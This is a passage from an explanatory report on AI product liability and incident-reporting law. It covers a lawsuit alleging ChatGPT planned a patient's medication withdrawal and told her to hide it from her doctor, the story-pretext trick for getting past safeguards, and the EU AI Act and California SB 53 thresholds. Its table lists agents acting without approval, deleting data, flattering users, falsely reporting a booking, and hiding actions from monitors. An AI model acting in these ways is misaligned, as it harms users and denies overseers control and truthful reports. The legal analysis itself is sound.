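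Causation is often the hardest thing for plaintiffs to prove, as the Wan case shows. According to the complaint, ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision but then devised a plan to cut Wan's medication to zero over about 25 days, advised her to hide the plan from her doctor and dismissed worrying symptoms. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and a test found a low level of the drug in her body. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes that these findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death. People with epilepsy can die this way while taking their medication, and she might have stopped taking hers without a chatbot's help. The chat records are still important evidence because they could show whether she followed the plan step by step.

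Her parents also make an unusual argument about alternative design. OpenAI's Model Spec treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. The complaint says that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). The comparison suggests that OpenAI can write firm rules, but it doesn't show that a ban on medication advice would do more good than harm, since OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. A narrower rule would be easier to defend, such as never writing a schedule for stopping a prescribed medicine without a doctor's approval. OpenAI called the circumstances heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising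 when someone needs urgent care.

Companies also blame misuse, as OpenAI did in *Raine*. This defence is strongest when nobody could reasonably have predicted what the user did. It is weaker when a teenager gets past a safeguard by claiming to be writing a story, because companies have known about that trick for years. Courts can still reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault, and the EU directive allows this too. In the Florida shooting cases, OpenAI similarly argues that it isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. Whether a court accepts that may depend on how much ChatGPT added to facts that the gunman could have found elsewhere.

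### Small type and flooded roads

Vehicle recalls show that a fault can look minor and still break the law. On Nielsen's scale, the small type on Tesla's warning lights might look like a cosmetic problem, and a software update could fix it. But a federal standard requires letters at least an eighth of an inch high, so the cars broke the law whether or not anyone had misread a light. The EU directive's presumption about mandatory safety rules works similarly. If a law required health chatbots to display an emergency number and one left it out, a court could presume that the chatbot was defective when a user in crisis came to harm.

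Waymo's two recalls in 2026, over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, concerned driving behaviour. An unreasonable risk is enough to meet NHTSA's definition of a safety defect, even if a passenger in a car moving smoothly along an empty, closed lane might think it was driving unusually well.

No passenger could have won an injury claim over either event, because nobody was hurt. A product liability case requires a victim, so a company that treats the absence of lawsuits as a sign of safety will find out about its worst flaws only after someone has been hurt.

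### When a company has to tell the authorities

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

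The EU's AI Act requires only some AI companies to report serious incidents. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for a first report, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. A similar duty covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

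California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models and has a much higher threshold. It defines a *critical safety incident* as one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
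- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in specified ways such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

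Most of the harmful behaviours that a triager sees fall below both thresholds. The table assumes that the developer is large enough for both laws to apply:

| Event | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A model mentions goblins | No | No |
| An agent buys a $400 ticket without approval | Almost certainly not | No |
| An agent deletes the only copy of a thesis | Probably not | No |
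| An assistant flatters thousands of people into poor decisions | Not unless serious harm follows | No |
| A patient dies after a false "Booked!" | Yes | Probably not, because the developer hasn't lost control of the model |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitors, and nobody is hurt | Probably not | Yes, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

The last two rows have opposite results because the EU definition depends mainly on harm that has already happened, while California's law covers catastrophes and the loss of control that might lead to one. A chatbot could contribute to several suicides without meeting California's definition. The April 2025 flattery would have been hard to report under either law on the day OpenAI noticed it, because the company knew the model was misbehaving but didn't yet know of a specific serious injury.

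A company should still keep records of events below these thresholds. If a user later sues in the EU, a court can order the company to disclose what it knew about the behaviour, and will presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply.
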